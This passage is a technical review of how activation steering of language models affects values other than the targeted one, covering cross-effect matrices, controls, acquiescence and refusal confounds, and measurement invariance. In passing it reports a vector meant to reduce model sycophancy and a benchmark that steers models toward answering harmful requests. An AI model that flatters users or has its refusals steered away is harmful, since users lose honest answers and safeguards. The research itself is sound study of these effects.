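The argument is much stronger if you measure only two scores. The average weights on tradition and authority over a set of prompts form a matrix with two rows. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the matrix's null space has at least 4,094 dimensions, whatever the model. To first order, then, you can't determine a vector from its effects on tradition and authority.

The experiments are weaker than the algebra. In the main test, adding random perpendicular vectors of length one to v barely changed the trait scores, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state the length of v. If it were 10, the added vector would turn v by less than six degrees, and similar scores would be unsurprising. They also plot the trait scores at several strengths without stating how much v itself changed them, so the scores could be similar because v has little effect.

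A second test used vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length. Adding one moved the logits 54 to 105% as much as v had, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further. But a random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so the replacement covers about 1.41 times as much distance in activation space as adding a perpendicular vector. If only distance mattered, adding the perpendicular vector would move the logits about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. In Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

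In a third test, on different kinds of prompt, v and v + n differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this difference to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation and so should make the difference look smaller.

Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that steering directions are not unique, because their steering clearly worked. They compared their computed directions with directions taken from the same models answering honestly, and found the two nearly perpendicular, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05. Yet in three of the six models, the computed direction restored almost as much accuracy as the one from honest answers, and in two others only the computed direction worked.

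Non-uniqueness also explains why the angle between two value vectors is a poor guide to how much steering one value affects the other. Suppose n is in the null space for both values but isn't perpendicular to the tradition vector. Adding the right multiple of n to the authority vector makes the two vectors perpendicular. This could reduce their cosine from 0.6 to zero without changing, to first order, either vector's effect on either value.

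Many different vectors raise tradition by the same amount, which leaves room to look for one that doesn't also change authority. To first order, the 4,096-dimensional vectors that raise average tradition by one unit form a set with 4,095 dimensions. Requiring no change in average authority removes only one more dimension, unless the two gradients are parallel, so a suitable vector almost always exists. The difficulty is finding one that is short enough to leave the text intact and that still works on prompts that weren't used to compute it.

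## Measuring what steering one value does to the others

The direct way to check whether a vector raises tradition without changing authority is to steer with it and measure both values. With several values, the measurements form a cross-effect matrix, which has one row for each steered value and one column for each measured value. The diagonal cells contain the target effects, and all other cells contain cross-effects.

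### Filling the matrix

The researcher has the model answer a set of prompts without steering and scores each answer on every value. They then steer one value at several positive and negative strengths, collect new answers to the same prompts, and score those on every value. They repeat this for each value to fill the matrix. Each cell holds the average change in score from the unsteered answers, either at one chosen strength or as a slope across strengths.

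Suppose the result for three values, on ten-point scales, looks like this:

| Steered value | Change in tradition | Change in authority | Change in kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Authority | 0.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Kindness | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

Braun steers at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and also measures the share of prompts on which the score moves the wrong way. A similar measurement for the other values would reveal cross-effects that cancel out in the average.

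A large matrix takes a lot of computing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours, which takes about 128,000 answers per model, each scored on all 67. If all 4,422 cross-effects in that matrix were zero, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 220. The paper therefore divides each average by its standard error and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the flagged cross-effects below 5%. It also builds the matrix twice from separate sets of prompts to check whether the same cross-effects appear both times.

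A cell that the test doesn't flag may still be nonzero. To claim that authority didn't change, a researcher needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within the tolerance. Suppose the change in authority varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval extends about 0.4 points either side of the average, so even an estimate of exactly zero couldn't rule out a change larger than the earlier example's tolerance of 0.25 points. The researcher would need about 250 prompts to rule that out.

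The scores also have to register small changes. *VALUEFLOW* had several language models rate how strongly texts support a value, from −10 to 10, and found that the sign of the rating differed between judges 48% of the time. When the judges ranked texts against one another instead, this fell to 29%. Using a single judge avoids the disagreement but introduces that judge's biases into the matrix.

### Ratios, differences and sums

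The simplest summary is the entanglement ratio, which compares one cross-effect with the target effect in the same row:

E = |change in the other value| / |change in the target value|

In the example, steering tradition gives a ratio of 1.2/2.0 = 0.6 for authority, while steering authority gives a ratio of 0.4/2.4 = 0.17 for tradition.

Mueller and colleagues use two measures that cover all the values at once. Selectivity divides the target effect by the sum of the other entries in its row, ignoring signs. For tradition, this is 2.0/(1.2 + 0.4) = 1.25. Independence divides the target effect by the sum of the other entries in its column, again ignoring signs, which gives 2.0/(0.4 + 0.1) = 4.

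| | Selectivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| Authority | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Kindness | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Steering tradition changes the other values a good deal, but steering the other values hardly changes tradition. Selectivity is the relevant measure for the couple with the wedding rites, who want to steer tradition and are worried about what else will change. A high "independence" score doesn't mean that anyone can steer tradition independently. Both measures can exceed 1, since the denominator leaves out the target effect, and both tend to fall as researchers add more values. A selectivity of 1.25 among three values is therefore much worse than 1.25 among twenty.

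Ratios become erratic when the target barely moves. In the Big Five experiment, one perpendicular vector moved neuroticism by 0.1 and extraversion by 1.1, an entanglement ratio of 11. A difference avoids this problem. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) subtracts the change in a competing score from the change in the target score:

S = (change in tradition) − (change in authority)

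For the tradition vector, S is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. A vector that raises both values equally scores zero, however strong it is. But S, like the score that Pan and colleagues use, also goes up when authority falls, even if the user wanted authority left alone.

The ethical-frameworks paper also splits two vectors into a shared part s, which is their average, and a specific part d, which is half their difference. One vector is then s + d and the other is s − d. If both have length one and their cosine is c, the lengths of the two parts are

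‖s‖ = √((1 + c)/2) and ‖d‖ = √((1 − c)/2)

At a cosine of 0.9, the shared part has length 0.97 and the specific part 0.22. If the shared part raises both scores equally, all of S comes from the much shorter specific part. The paper concludes that vectors for rival ethical frameworks are interchangeable. A researcher who measured only the effect on the intended framework could easily have missed this interchangeability.

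The effects of steering two values at once are additive if each score changes by the sum of its changes when each value is steered alone. If so, steering tradition and kindness together would change tradition by 2.1, authority by 0.8 and kindness by 1.1.

If effects also grow in proportion to steering strength, a person can plan combinations from the matrix alone. To raise tradition by 2 without changing authority, they would steer tradition at 1.11 times its original strength and authority at −0.56 times. This combination would also lower kindness by about 0.1.

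Ogasawara and colleagues measure control over pairs of values more directly. They fix the steering strength for one trait, vary it for the other, and record how much the first trait's share of steered answers changes. For correlated pairs such as power and coordination, the standard deviation of that share averaged 0.142 with a baseline method and 0.084 with their orthogonal one. A method that couldn't move the trait would get a perfect score of zero, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the range over which each method can steer.

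### Controls

Almost any large enough push on the activations changes a model's answers somewhat. Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much of a cross-effect is due to the push itself. Suppose random vectors raise authority by 0.5 on average, perhaps because they make the model default to telling people to consult someone, and lower tradition by 0.1. The tradition vector then raises authority by only 0.7 more than a random vector does and tradition by 2.1 more, so the difference S becomes 1.4 instead of 0.8. Subtracting one score from the other removes a generic effect only if the effect is the same on both scores, as the ethical-frameworks paper notes in its derivation.

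Methods should be compared at equal target effect. A weak vector nearly always has smaller cross-effects than a strong one, and dividing by the target effect corrects for this only if the target effect and the cross-effects grow in proportion to strength. Steering with each method at several strengths and comparing them where tradition rises by the same two points is safer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does something similar, plotting the average of eleven side-effect measures against how strongly the answers express the target concept. It also uses a million random weightings to check whether the result depends on weighting all eleven measures equally. Other methods almost never beat plain prompting on both concept expression and side effects, so any test of a steering vector should include a written instruction for comparison.

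The final test must use prompts that were not used to choose the vector. Suppose a researcher tries fifty vectors that all raise authority by 0.5, and estimates each effect with a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of the fifty estimates will be about 0.05 on average. That vector will look almost perfectly selective, but it will still raise authority by 0.5 on fresh prompts.

Finally, someone has to check that the steered answers still make sense. If the unsteered model scores 7 on authority and strong steering turns its advice into gibberish, a judge may give the gibberish a neutral 5. The matrix would then show a two-point drop in authority, even though the text expresses no values.

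### Separate features with overlapping effects

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By repeating some of the training sentences, they could control how strongly two labels were correlated, such as positive sentiment and science. They then trained linear probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations that Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B produced for these sentences.

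The language models stayed frozen, so the planted correlations could change what the probes and autoencoders learned but not how the models process sentiment or science. The experiment therefore tests whether confounded examples produce worse steering tools, not whether training a language model on correlated text makes its values harder to separate.

The tools worked well by correlational measures. For each concept, the researchers found the feature that correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations. Probes, which have the advantage of training on labels, did best up to planted correlations of 0.9, although their scores began to fall above 0.5. Scores for autoencoders trained on differences between activations stayed steady up to a correlation of 1. This is puzzling, because Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two concepts that always occur together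 without further assumptions. Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

They therefore expected steering to be selective. For each label, they took the autoencoder feature that tracked it best, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used a probe on the final layer to measure the change in every label. Average selectivity was low:

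| Type of autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The denominator sums over seven to nine labels of other concepts, depending on the concept, so a feature that moved every label equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a score of 0.25, the average cross-effect is about half the target effect, and at 0.84 it is about a seventh. The best single features reached 1.29, so selective steering was possible for some concepts.

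Selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons when the planted correlation went from 0.1 to 0.9. It should have fallen if confounded examples were the main cause of the cross-effects, so the cause is more likely to lie in the frozen language model or the steering method. Steering at five times a feature's usual maximum may push activations outside the range that normally occurs in the model. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output.

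But when the researchers steered two features at once, the sum of their separate effects explained at least 98% of the variance. This held even at a planted correlation of 0.9, with strengths from 0.1 to 5.

This additivity is consistent with the low selectivity. Additivity means that the effect of one vector doesn't depend on whether the other is in use. Each vector can still change several values, and those changes will add up when both vectors are applied.

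With the standard autoencoders, cross-effects averaged around half the target effect, which is large enough for the 98% figure to be good evidence that effects add. Had effects of that size failed to add, the figure would have dropped to about 50%. Tiny cross-effects would have made it much weaker evidence. If the second feature should have added 10% to the effect of the first and in fact added nothing, the sum would still explain about 98% of the variance over this range of strengths. For these features, at least, the effects do add, and someone could use this to cancel cross-effects in the way described above.

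### Two cultural axes in three small models

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud checked whether steering a model along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map also moves it along the other. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal settings, then selected 600 by hand. Each dilemma has two options, one for each end of an axis. In one, a company is thinking of replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The score is the probability the model gives to one option relative to the other. They derived the steering vectors from half of the dilemmas and tested them on the other half.

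In all three models, steering one axis moved the other by most of the same distance. Adding a written profile of a person from the target country reduced the entanglement ratio:

| Model | Vector alone | Vector with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The result for Llama with a profile has a standard deviation of 0.19, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement also varied by type of dilemma, with Llama's ratio falling to 0.36 on legal dilemmas but staying at 0.83 on workplace ones. The workplace ratio didn't improve in any model. Steering with a profile also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 61% to between 53 and 54%.

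The two axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. Dang and colleagues suggest that the link inside the models mirrors this real dependency.

The ratio and the correlation measure different things, since only the ratio comes from an intervention. Even as a forecast, a correlation of 0.474 means only that a country one standard deviation above average on one axis is typically about half a standard deviation above average on the other. Predicting a ratio from it would also require the spread of each axis. The measured ratios range from 0.36 to 0.89 across models and settings, so almost any positive correlation among people would have seemed to match some of them.

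Even a perfect match would not show that the two correlations have the same cause. Countries might score high on both axes because they are rich and have good schools, for instance, but a language model has neither income nor schooling. It could have learned the association from text that people in those countries wrote. The correlation across countries would then have led to the one in the model, but the cross-effect would still come from a mechanism inside the model, and a different steering vector might avoid it.

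The link could also come from the dilemmas. One item on the traditional axis is about whether abortion is ever justifiable, and one on the survival axis is about whether homosexuality is. A vector that only made the model more permissive about sex and reproduction would move both scores. Because the same model wrote the options for both axes, any phrasing common to the secular and self-expressive options would also end up in both vectors.

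Breaking the matrix down by item would help tell these explanations apart. If steering the traditional axis changed answers about homosexuality but not about trust, happiness or petitions, a narrow overlap between two items would account for most of the result. If it changed all five survival items, the link would have to be broader than permissiveness.

### When a cross-effect counts as a success

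As mentioned earlier, Abootorabi and colleagues count cross-effects in a method's favour if they follow Schwartz's circle. They built vectors for 20 values with seven methods, drawing on a dataset of 26,428 questions with two answers each. These are the rank correlations between the vectors' similarities and those that the circle implies, for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
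|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference of averages in autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Three methods optimised on answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.51 indicates a real but loose resemblance. The evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value of about 10⁻¹³ suggests, because that calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent when they all come from the same 20 vectors.

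Some of the resemblance comes from the example texts, many of which express more than one value. A text about tradition may also count as a text about conformity, and the two vectors will then overlap for the reason described earlier. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample in which about half of the texts had a single label. The highest figure fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the figure for plain differences of averages fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may explain part of these decreases. A sample with only single-label texts might lower the figures further.

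They then measured a full 20 × 20 matrix of changes in how often the model picks the answer that expresses a value. Before comparing it with the circle, they subtracted the average of each row and each column. This removes differences between strong and weak vectors and between values that are easy and hard to shift. But it also removes any effect that a vector has on all the other values alike. If steering tradition raised every other value by five points, its row would be zero after the subtraction. The adjusted matrix therefore shows which cross-effects are larger than others, but it can't show whether any of them are large.

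Vectors built from activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 means that the average adjusted effect declines at every step from neighbours on the circle to opposites. The optimised vectors scored between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, where opposites tended to gain more than neighbours. Individual cells are very noisy because only 20 of each value's 200 examples were used for testing, so a single question can move a cell by five percentage points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it averages over many cells, 40 at most distances.

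The methods in this comparison didn't raise their targets equally in Llama. The optimised vectors raised theirs by 6 to 7.5 percentage points, and three of the four other methods by 17.6 to 19.9. Stronger steering makes a pattern easier to see above the noise. Across all 14 combinations of method and model, how closely the cross-effects followed the circle correlated at 0.78 with the gain on the target and at 0.84 with how closely the vectors resembled the circle. Fourteen cases are far too few to tell those correlations apart. Steering strength is a less likely explanation in Qwen, where the target gains were closer together.

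Whether such cross-effects are good depends on the request. Someone who asks the model to speak as a traditional grandmother would expect her to value good manners as well as the old rites. A vector that increases conformity along with tradition makes the character believable without the user having to list every trait. The same vector doesn't work for the couple who want to keep the rites without obeying the priest.

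Predictable cross-effects are still better for the couple than unpredictable ones, because they can offset a change they know is coming. To do so, they need a measured matrix, since the circle doesn't give the size of the effect in their own model. Measures based on the circle also can't identify the vector they would like best. A vector that raised tradition and left the other 19 values unchanged would score zero for following the circle, but so could one with large, haphazard effects. To find out which of these two the optimised vectors resemble more, one would have to compare the sizes of their cross-effects before any subtraction.

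### Opposed targets and wider side effects

The cross-effects described so far are mostly between values that people tend to hold together. *VALUEFLOW* also tested opposed values. It steered ten models with written instructions to value or reject something, either slightly or strongly. When an instruction named two similar values, the effects were roughly additive. When the two values were opposed, the effect on one tended to dominate. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one a great deal while the other fell only a little or even rose. When an instruction named five values, the one that the model was told to value strongly dominated the result.

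Conformity hardly responded to instructions even on its own, so this result may not be a failure of additivity. In one test, models told to reject conformity still scored 4.7 on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 7.1 when told to value it. The combined instruction should therefore be compared with the sum of the two separate effects, not with an equal fall in both values. The wording of the target also mattered, as the score fell to −1.7 when the instruction named the two parts of conformity, following rules and not upsetting people. These results are for prompts. Activation vectors gave only limited control when *VALUEFLOW* tried them in one model.

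Steering can also change things that no one has listed as values. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It steered them towards answering harmful requests, towards fewer hallucinations or towards less bias, and measured side effects with 17 datasets in seven areas. Social behaviours such as flattering the user worsened most, with one score worsening by 76%. Reasoning barely changed, with average effects below 2%. The same steering could have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

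Their summary measure is the root mean square of the changes in everything outside the target area. It ignores the direction of the changes and doesn't distinguish one large change from many small ones. With 16 datasets, a 40-point change in one and none in the rest gives the same result, 10, as a 10-point change in all of them. They also divide the gain on the target by this measure and interpret a negative ratio as more side effects than benefits. But a root mean square is never negative, so a negative ratio means the target moved the wrong way.

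Siu and colleagues also tried two ways to limit side effects. By default, they discarded vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary requests. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled those the vector was meant for. For harmful requests, this conditional steering worked as well as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects. It did badly for bias, probably because prompts about bias look too much like ordinary ones. The couple would have a similar problem. Their question about the wedding involves both the rites and the priest, so a rule that decides which prompts to steer can't separate tradition from authority.

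## Checking that steering moved the value and not only the answers

A cross-effect matrix compares scores with and without steering, so it relies on a score meaning the same thing in both conditions. If a model steered towards tradition agrees more often that the couple should listen to their priest, it may now give more weight to authority. Or it may have become more likely to agree with any statement, in which case it would also agree more often that they should ignore him.

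### Agreeing with both sides

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found this problem in a vector meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic. The vector was the average difference between activations before the model disagreed with a user and before it agreed. Buchan then gave the model opposing claims on 25 topics, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On topics where the unsteered model had agreed with both sides, steering cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 to 20%, depending on the analysis. A test with only the false statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with those even without steering.

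Buchan argues that the vector still affects sycophantic agreement more than factual agreement, since both started above 90%. But rates near 100% can hide large differences in confidence. With 20 answers per statement, one that the model accepts with probability 0.98 looks the same as one it accepts with probability 0.99999, and moderate steering might reverse only the first.

Presenting both sides also lets a researcher split the effect in two. Let F be the model's average agreement with statements in favour of tradition, and R its average agreement with statements against it. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a general bias towards one end of the scale, and noise. For changes under steering, their formulas become

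change in regard for tradition = (ΔF − ΔR) / 2

change in readiness to agree = (ΔF + ΔR) / 2

If steering raises F by 1.0 and R by 0.6, regard for tradition has risen by only 0.2, and readiness to agree by 0.8.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with statements expressing a trait agreed less with statements opposing it, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the other, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81. By this measure, response bias explains 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Bias can therefore affect models' answers much more than the trait does, but these figures describe differences between unsteered models, so they don't show how much of a steering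 effect is bias.

Another control is to apply the steering vector to unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1 while it answered yes-or-no questions whose normal answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise, which rules out a general push towards yes in that experiment.

### Declining to answer, or answering more strongly

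A model can also appear to lose a value because it answers less often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied this on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. Some of its questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". On these, the bias score is a product:

score = share of questions answered × lean towards the stereotype among the answers

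On questions about religion, steering Qwen2.5-7B raised the lean among answered questions from about 0.09 to 0.15. The score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, because it is the lean multiplied by the share of questions answered, and that share fell from 0.845 to 0.485. In a separate check on 1,500 questions with a definite answer, steering switched the model's answer to "unknown" on 21% of them.

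Answering less often accounted for more than half of the change in score in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering hardly changed the answer rate and reduced the lean in all six categories tested, though only on questions with a definite answer.

The couple's questions have the same weakness. If the steered model replies "it's up to you" on half of the prompts, and the researcher scores each of those replies as 5 out of 10, the model's estimated weights on tradition and authority both halve. It is better to report how often the model gives advice and compute the weights only from prompts where it does so both with and without steering. But those prompts may be unusual. Li and colleagues found that more than half of an apparent worsening in bias came from changes in which kinds of question the model answered.

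Steering may also strengthen whatever preference the model already has. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to the pretrained Gemma-3-4B. The answer the model had already favoured gained more than the other, even when it was wrong. They tested steering in only one model, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but the result is worrying for anyone who measures values with crossed cases.

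In the earlier table, the model gave the four versions of the wedding question scores of 9, 6, 5 and 2, which put its weight on tradition at 4 and its weight on authority at 3. A constant push towards recommending the rites would not change either weight, because each weight is a difference between scores. But if steering moves every score a quarter further from the average of 5.5, the scores become 9.9, 6.1, 4.9 and 1.1, and the weights rise to 5 and 3.75. The scores have only become more extreme, but the change could be mistaken for a large cross-effect. Varying an irrelevant consideration too, such as the cost of the rites, would help to detect this. If the weight on cost also rises by a quarter, neither tradition nor authority has gained relative to it.

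### When another model does the scoring

If a language model scores the advice, its scoring tendencies affect the result too. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer one score for the trait and another for coherence, and researchers choose layers that keep coherence at 50 or more out of 100. Text can get much worse without falling below that limit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the request is in the prompt.

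A judge might score rambling advice as less deferential, or warm advice as more respectful of elders. To test this, a researcher can rewrite unsteered answers to be warmer, shorter or less coherent without changing what they recommend, and have the judge score them again. If the authority score changes as much as it did under steering, the cross-effect may come from how the judge scores style.

Testing the steered model in a second format is also a useful check, though the results can be hard to interpret. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors that shifted multiple-choice personality answers had no observable effect when the prompt described an extroverted character. The vectors may have changed only the default answers, or the description may have had a stronger influence than the vectors.

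### Measurement invariance with and without steering

Psychologists have a general name for the property that all these artefacts violate. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition of measurement invariance that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the latent factor, g for the group and F for the probability distribution. Here the two groups are the same prompts with and without steering. If the definition holds, then at any given level of respect for authority, the model's answers have the same probability distribution with and without steering.

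Researchers usually test this in steps, using the factor model described earlier, in which an answer is an intercept plus a loading times the factor plus error. Each step adds a requirement:

| Step | What must be the same in both conditions | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load on which factor | The overall structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much the factor varies |
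| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The factor's average level |

Steering experiments compare average scores, so they require a test of scalar invariance, which checks that steering leaves the item intercepts unchanged as well as the loadings. A vector that makes the model agree with everything raises the intercepts, so it fails this test even if every loading stays the same.

A step usually passes if it lowers the comparative fit index (CFI) by no more than 0.01. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which covers problematic use of generative AI, applies this limit and also limits the rise in RMSEA to 0.015. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), the CFI fell by no more than 0.002 in comparisons by gender, family education and field of study, well within the limit.

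The limit can miss an effect on a single question. Suppose a scale has ten questions with loadings of 0.7, and steering's only effect is to raise the intercept of one of them by 0.3 standard deviations. In a very large sample with two independent groups, requiring equal intercepts lowers the CFI by only about 0.009, so the scale passes even though the value did not move.

Steered and unsteered answers come from the same prompts, so they are not independent groups. A prompt that draws a deferential answer without steering will probably draw one with it. A standard two-group analysis does not account for this pairing and overestimates the noise in the comparison. Treating repeated runs of the same prompt as independent underestimates the noise, because they add rows of data but no new cases. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*,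 warns against this and recommends averaging the repeats or using a model that accounts for the grouping.

For steering, the natural solution is to average the repeats, put the steered and unsteered answers to each prompt in the same row, and let each question's two errors correlate. The researcher can then replace the 0.01 limit with one from simulation, by generating many datasets with the same prompts and pairing in which only the factor moves and measuring how far the CFI falls by chance.

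### Changes in proportion to the loadings

Scalar invariance makes a prediction that someone can check by hand. If loadings and intercepts stay fixed, steering can change the average answer to a question only by moving the factor:

change in average answer = loading × change in factor

Suppose three questions about tradition have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a factor representing regard for tradition, and steering raises that factor by 0.5. The answers should rise by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If the third instead rises by 0.90, dividing each change by its loading gives 0.5, 0.5 and 2.25. The simplest explanation is that regard for tradition rose by 0.5 and steering had a separate effect of 0.70 on the third question. Perhaps that question mentions weddings, as did most of the texts used to make the steering vector. The total score would rise by 1.60 instead of 0.90, exaggerating the change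 in the value by almost 80%.

The factor could also have risen by 2.25 while something held the first two answers down. The changes alone can't rule this out, so researchers choose anchors in advance, which are questions they expect to work the same way in both groups. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four anchors to compare Black and White Americans and finds no support for scalar invariance in any of four surveys. It requires the anchors to have equal loadings but lets their intercepts differ. That is too lenient for steering, because if every intercept may shift, a rise of 0.40 could come from the intercept, the factor or any mixture of the two.

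The same reasoning applies to a cross-effect. Suppose three authority questions also have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and a fourth, worded against authority, has a loading of −0.6. Someone steers towards tradition, and the first three answers rise by 0.90 in total. That total could hide quite different changes:

| What steering changed | Loading 0.8 | Loading 0.6 | Loading 0.4 | Loading −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
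| Respect for authority, by 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Readiness to agree, by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One question only | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Only the top row shows a cross-effect on the value. The reversed question is by far the easiest way to distinguish that effect from readiness to agree. If changes vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 800 prompts to detect the difference of 0.10 on the first question, but about 22 to detect the difference of 0.60 on the reversed question.

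Some questions depend on both values, like the earlier one about following an elder's wishes about a ritual. The researcher can allow for this by giving such a question a loading on each factor:

change in answer = (tradition loading × change in tradition) + (authority loading × change in authority)

With eight questions, two factor changes then have to account for eight observed changes.

A fixed answer scale can also distort the proportions, because an average answer that is already 4.8 out of 5 can't rise by 0.40. For answers in a few ordered categories, Lin recommends testing the thresholds, which are the factor levels at which an answer moves from one category to the next. Choosing questions whose unsteered answers are near the middle of the scale also helps.

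### A test with steering as the outside variable

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) turns this proportionality into a formal test. A good fit to one factor shows only that the answers covary as if they had a single source. The structural interpretation is the further claim that other things affect the answers, and the answers predict other things, only through that factor.

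Their theorem concerns any outside variable Z, such as a treatment or a later outcome. Write E(Xᵢ | z) for the average answer to question i when Z has the value z, and λᵢ for the question's loading. For any two questions and any two values of Z,

λᵢ [E(Xⱼ | z) − E(Xⱼ | z*)] = λⱼ [E(Xᵢ | z) − E(Xᵢ | z*)]

This follows if each answer is a linear function of the factor plus independent error, and if Z is independent of the answers given the factor. Z doesn't have to cause the factor or result from it.

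VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the theorem to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-question survey that researchers usually treat as measuring one factor. Earlier work had found that people who agreed more with four of the questions were 15 to 28% less likely to die over the next four years. Agreement with the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", made almost no difference (2%). With data on 12,135 people, their test rejected a single structural factor (χ² = 57.25 with 4 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 10⁻¹¹).

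That test has to estimate the loadings, and to do so it assumes that the errors of different questions are independent. A second version needs neither the estimates nor the assumption, but Z must have at least three values. When Z was four groups defined by survival and earlier exercise, this version also rejected the structural interpretation.

Steering could serve as Z, and it suits the test well because the researcher decides when to apply it and can apply it repeatedly. No one appears to have published this use of the test. The researcher would estimate the loadings from unsteered answers, steer on the same prompts, and test whether the changes in the answers are proportional to the loadings. They would get the p-value by resampling whole prompts, because the published formulas assume independent cases. For two values, such as tradition and authority, they would fit the questions about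 both together and test whether changes in two factors account for the changes in all the answers.

The version of the test that doesn't need loadings only checks whether the questions change in the same ratio to one another at every value of Z, so it can miss a problem if the values of Z are just different steering strengths. If the changes are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.90 at one strength and exactly double at twice that strength, the ratios match and the test passes, even though the third question is responding to something else. Comparing different interventions, such as two vectors from different kinds of text and a written instruction, would be more informative. If each of them acts only through regard for tradition, they should all change the questions in the same ratio.

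Even passing the version with loadings would not prove that the factor is a value. Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers look most consistent on questionnaires with few reversed questions. Across 29 questionnaires, the share of reversed questions correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between answers. If every authority question favours authority, the factor may be a readiness to agree. A vector that increases agreement could then change all the answers in proportion to their loadings.

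The closest published experiment is in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), where Hsu, Chou and Chen steered models along directions for 16 questionnaire subscales, such as loneliness and empathic concern, and measured the change in all 16. After they removed row and column averages, the matrix of changes for Llama 8B Instruct correlated at 0.28 with the correlations between subscales in a sample of 272 Taiwanese students (p = 0.009). A separate run with difference-of-averages directions for nine subscales gave a correlation of 0.14 (p = 0.22).

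This is weak evidence that steering effects follow human correlations, because the directions in the first run came from regressions on the same students' scores. Subscales that correlate among the students would tend to get similar directions. Hsu and colleagues also averaged the questions within each subscale, so we can't tell whether a whole subscale moved or only one of its questions.

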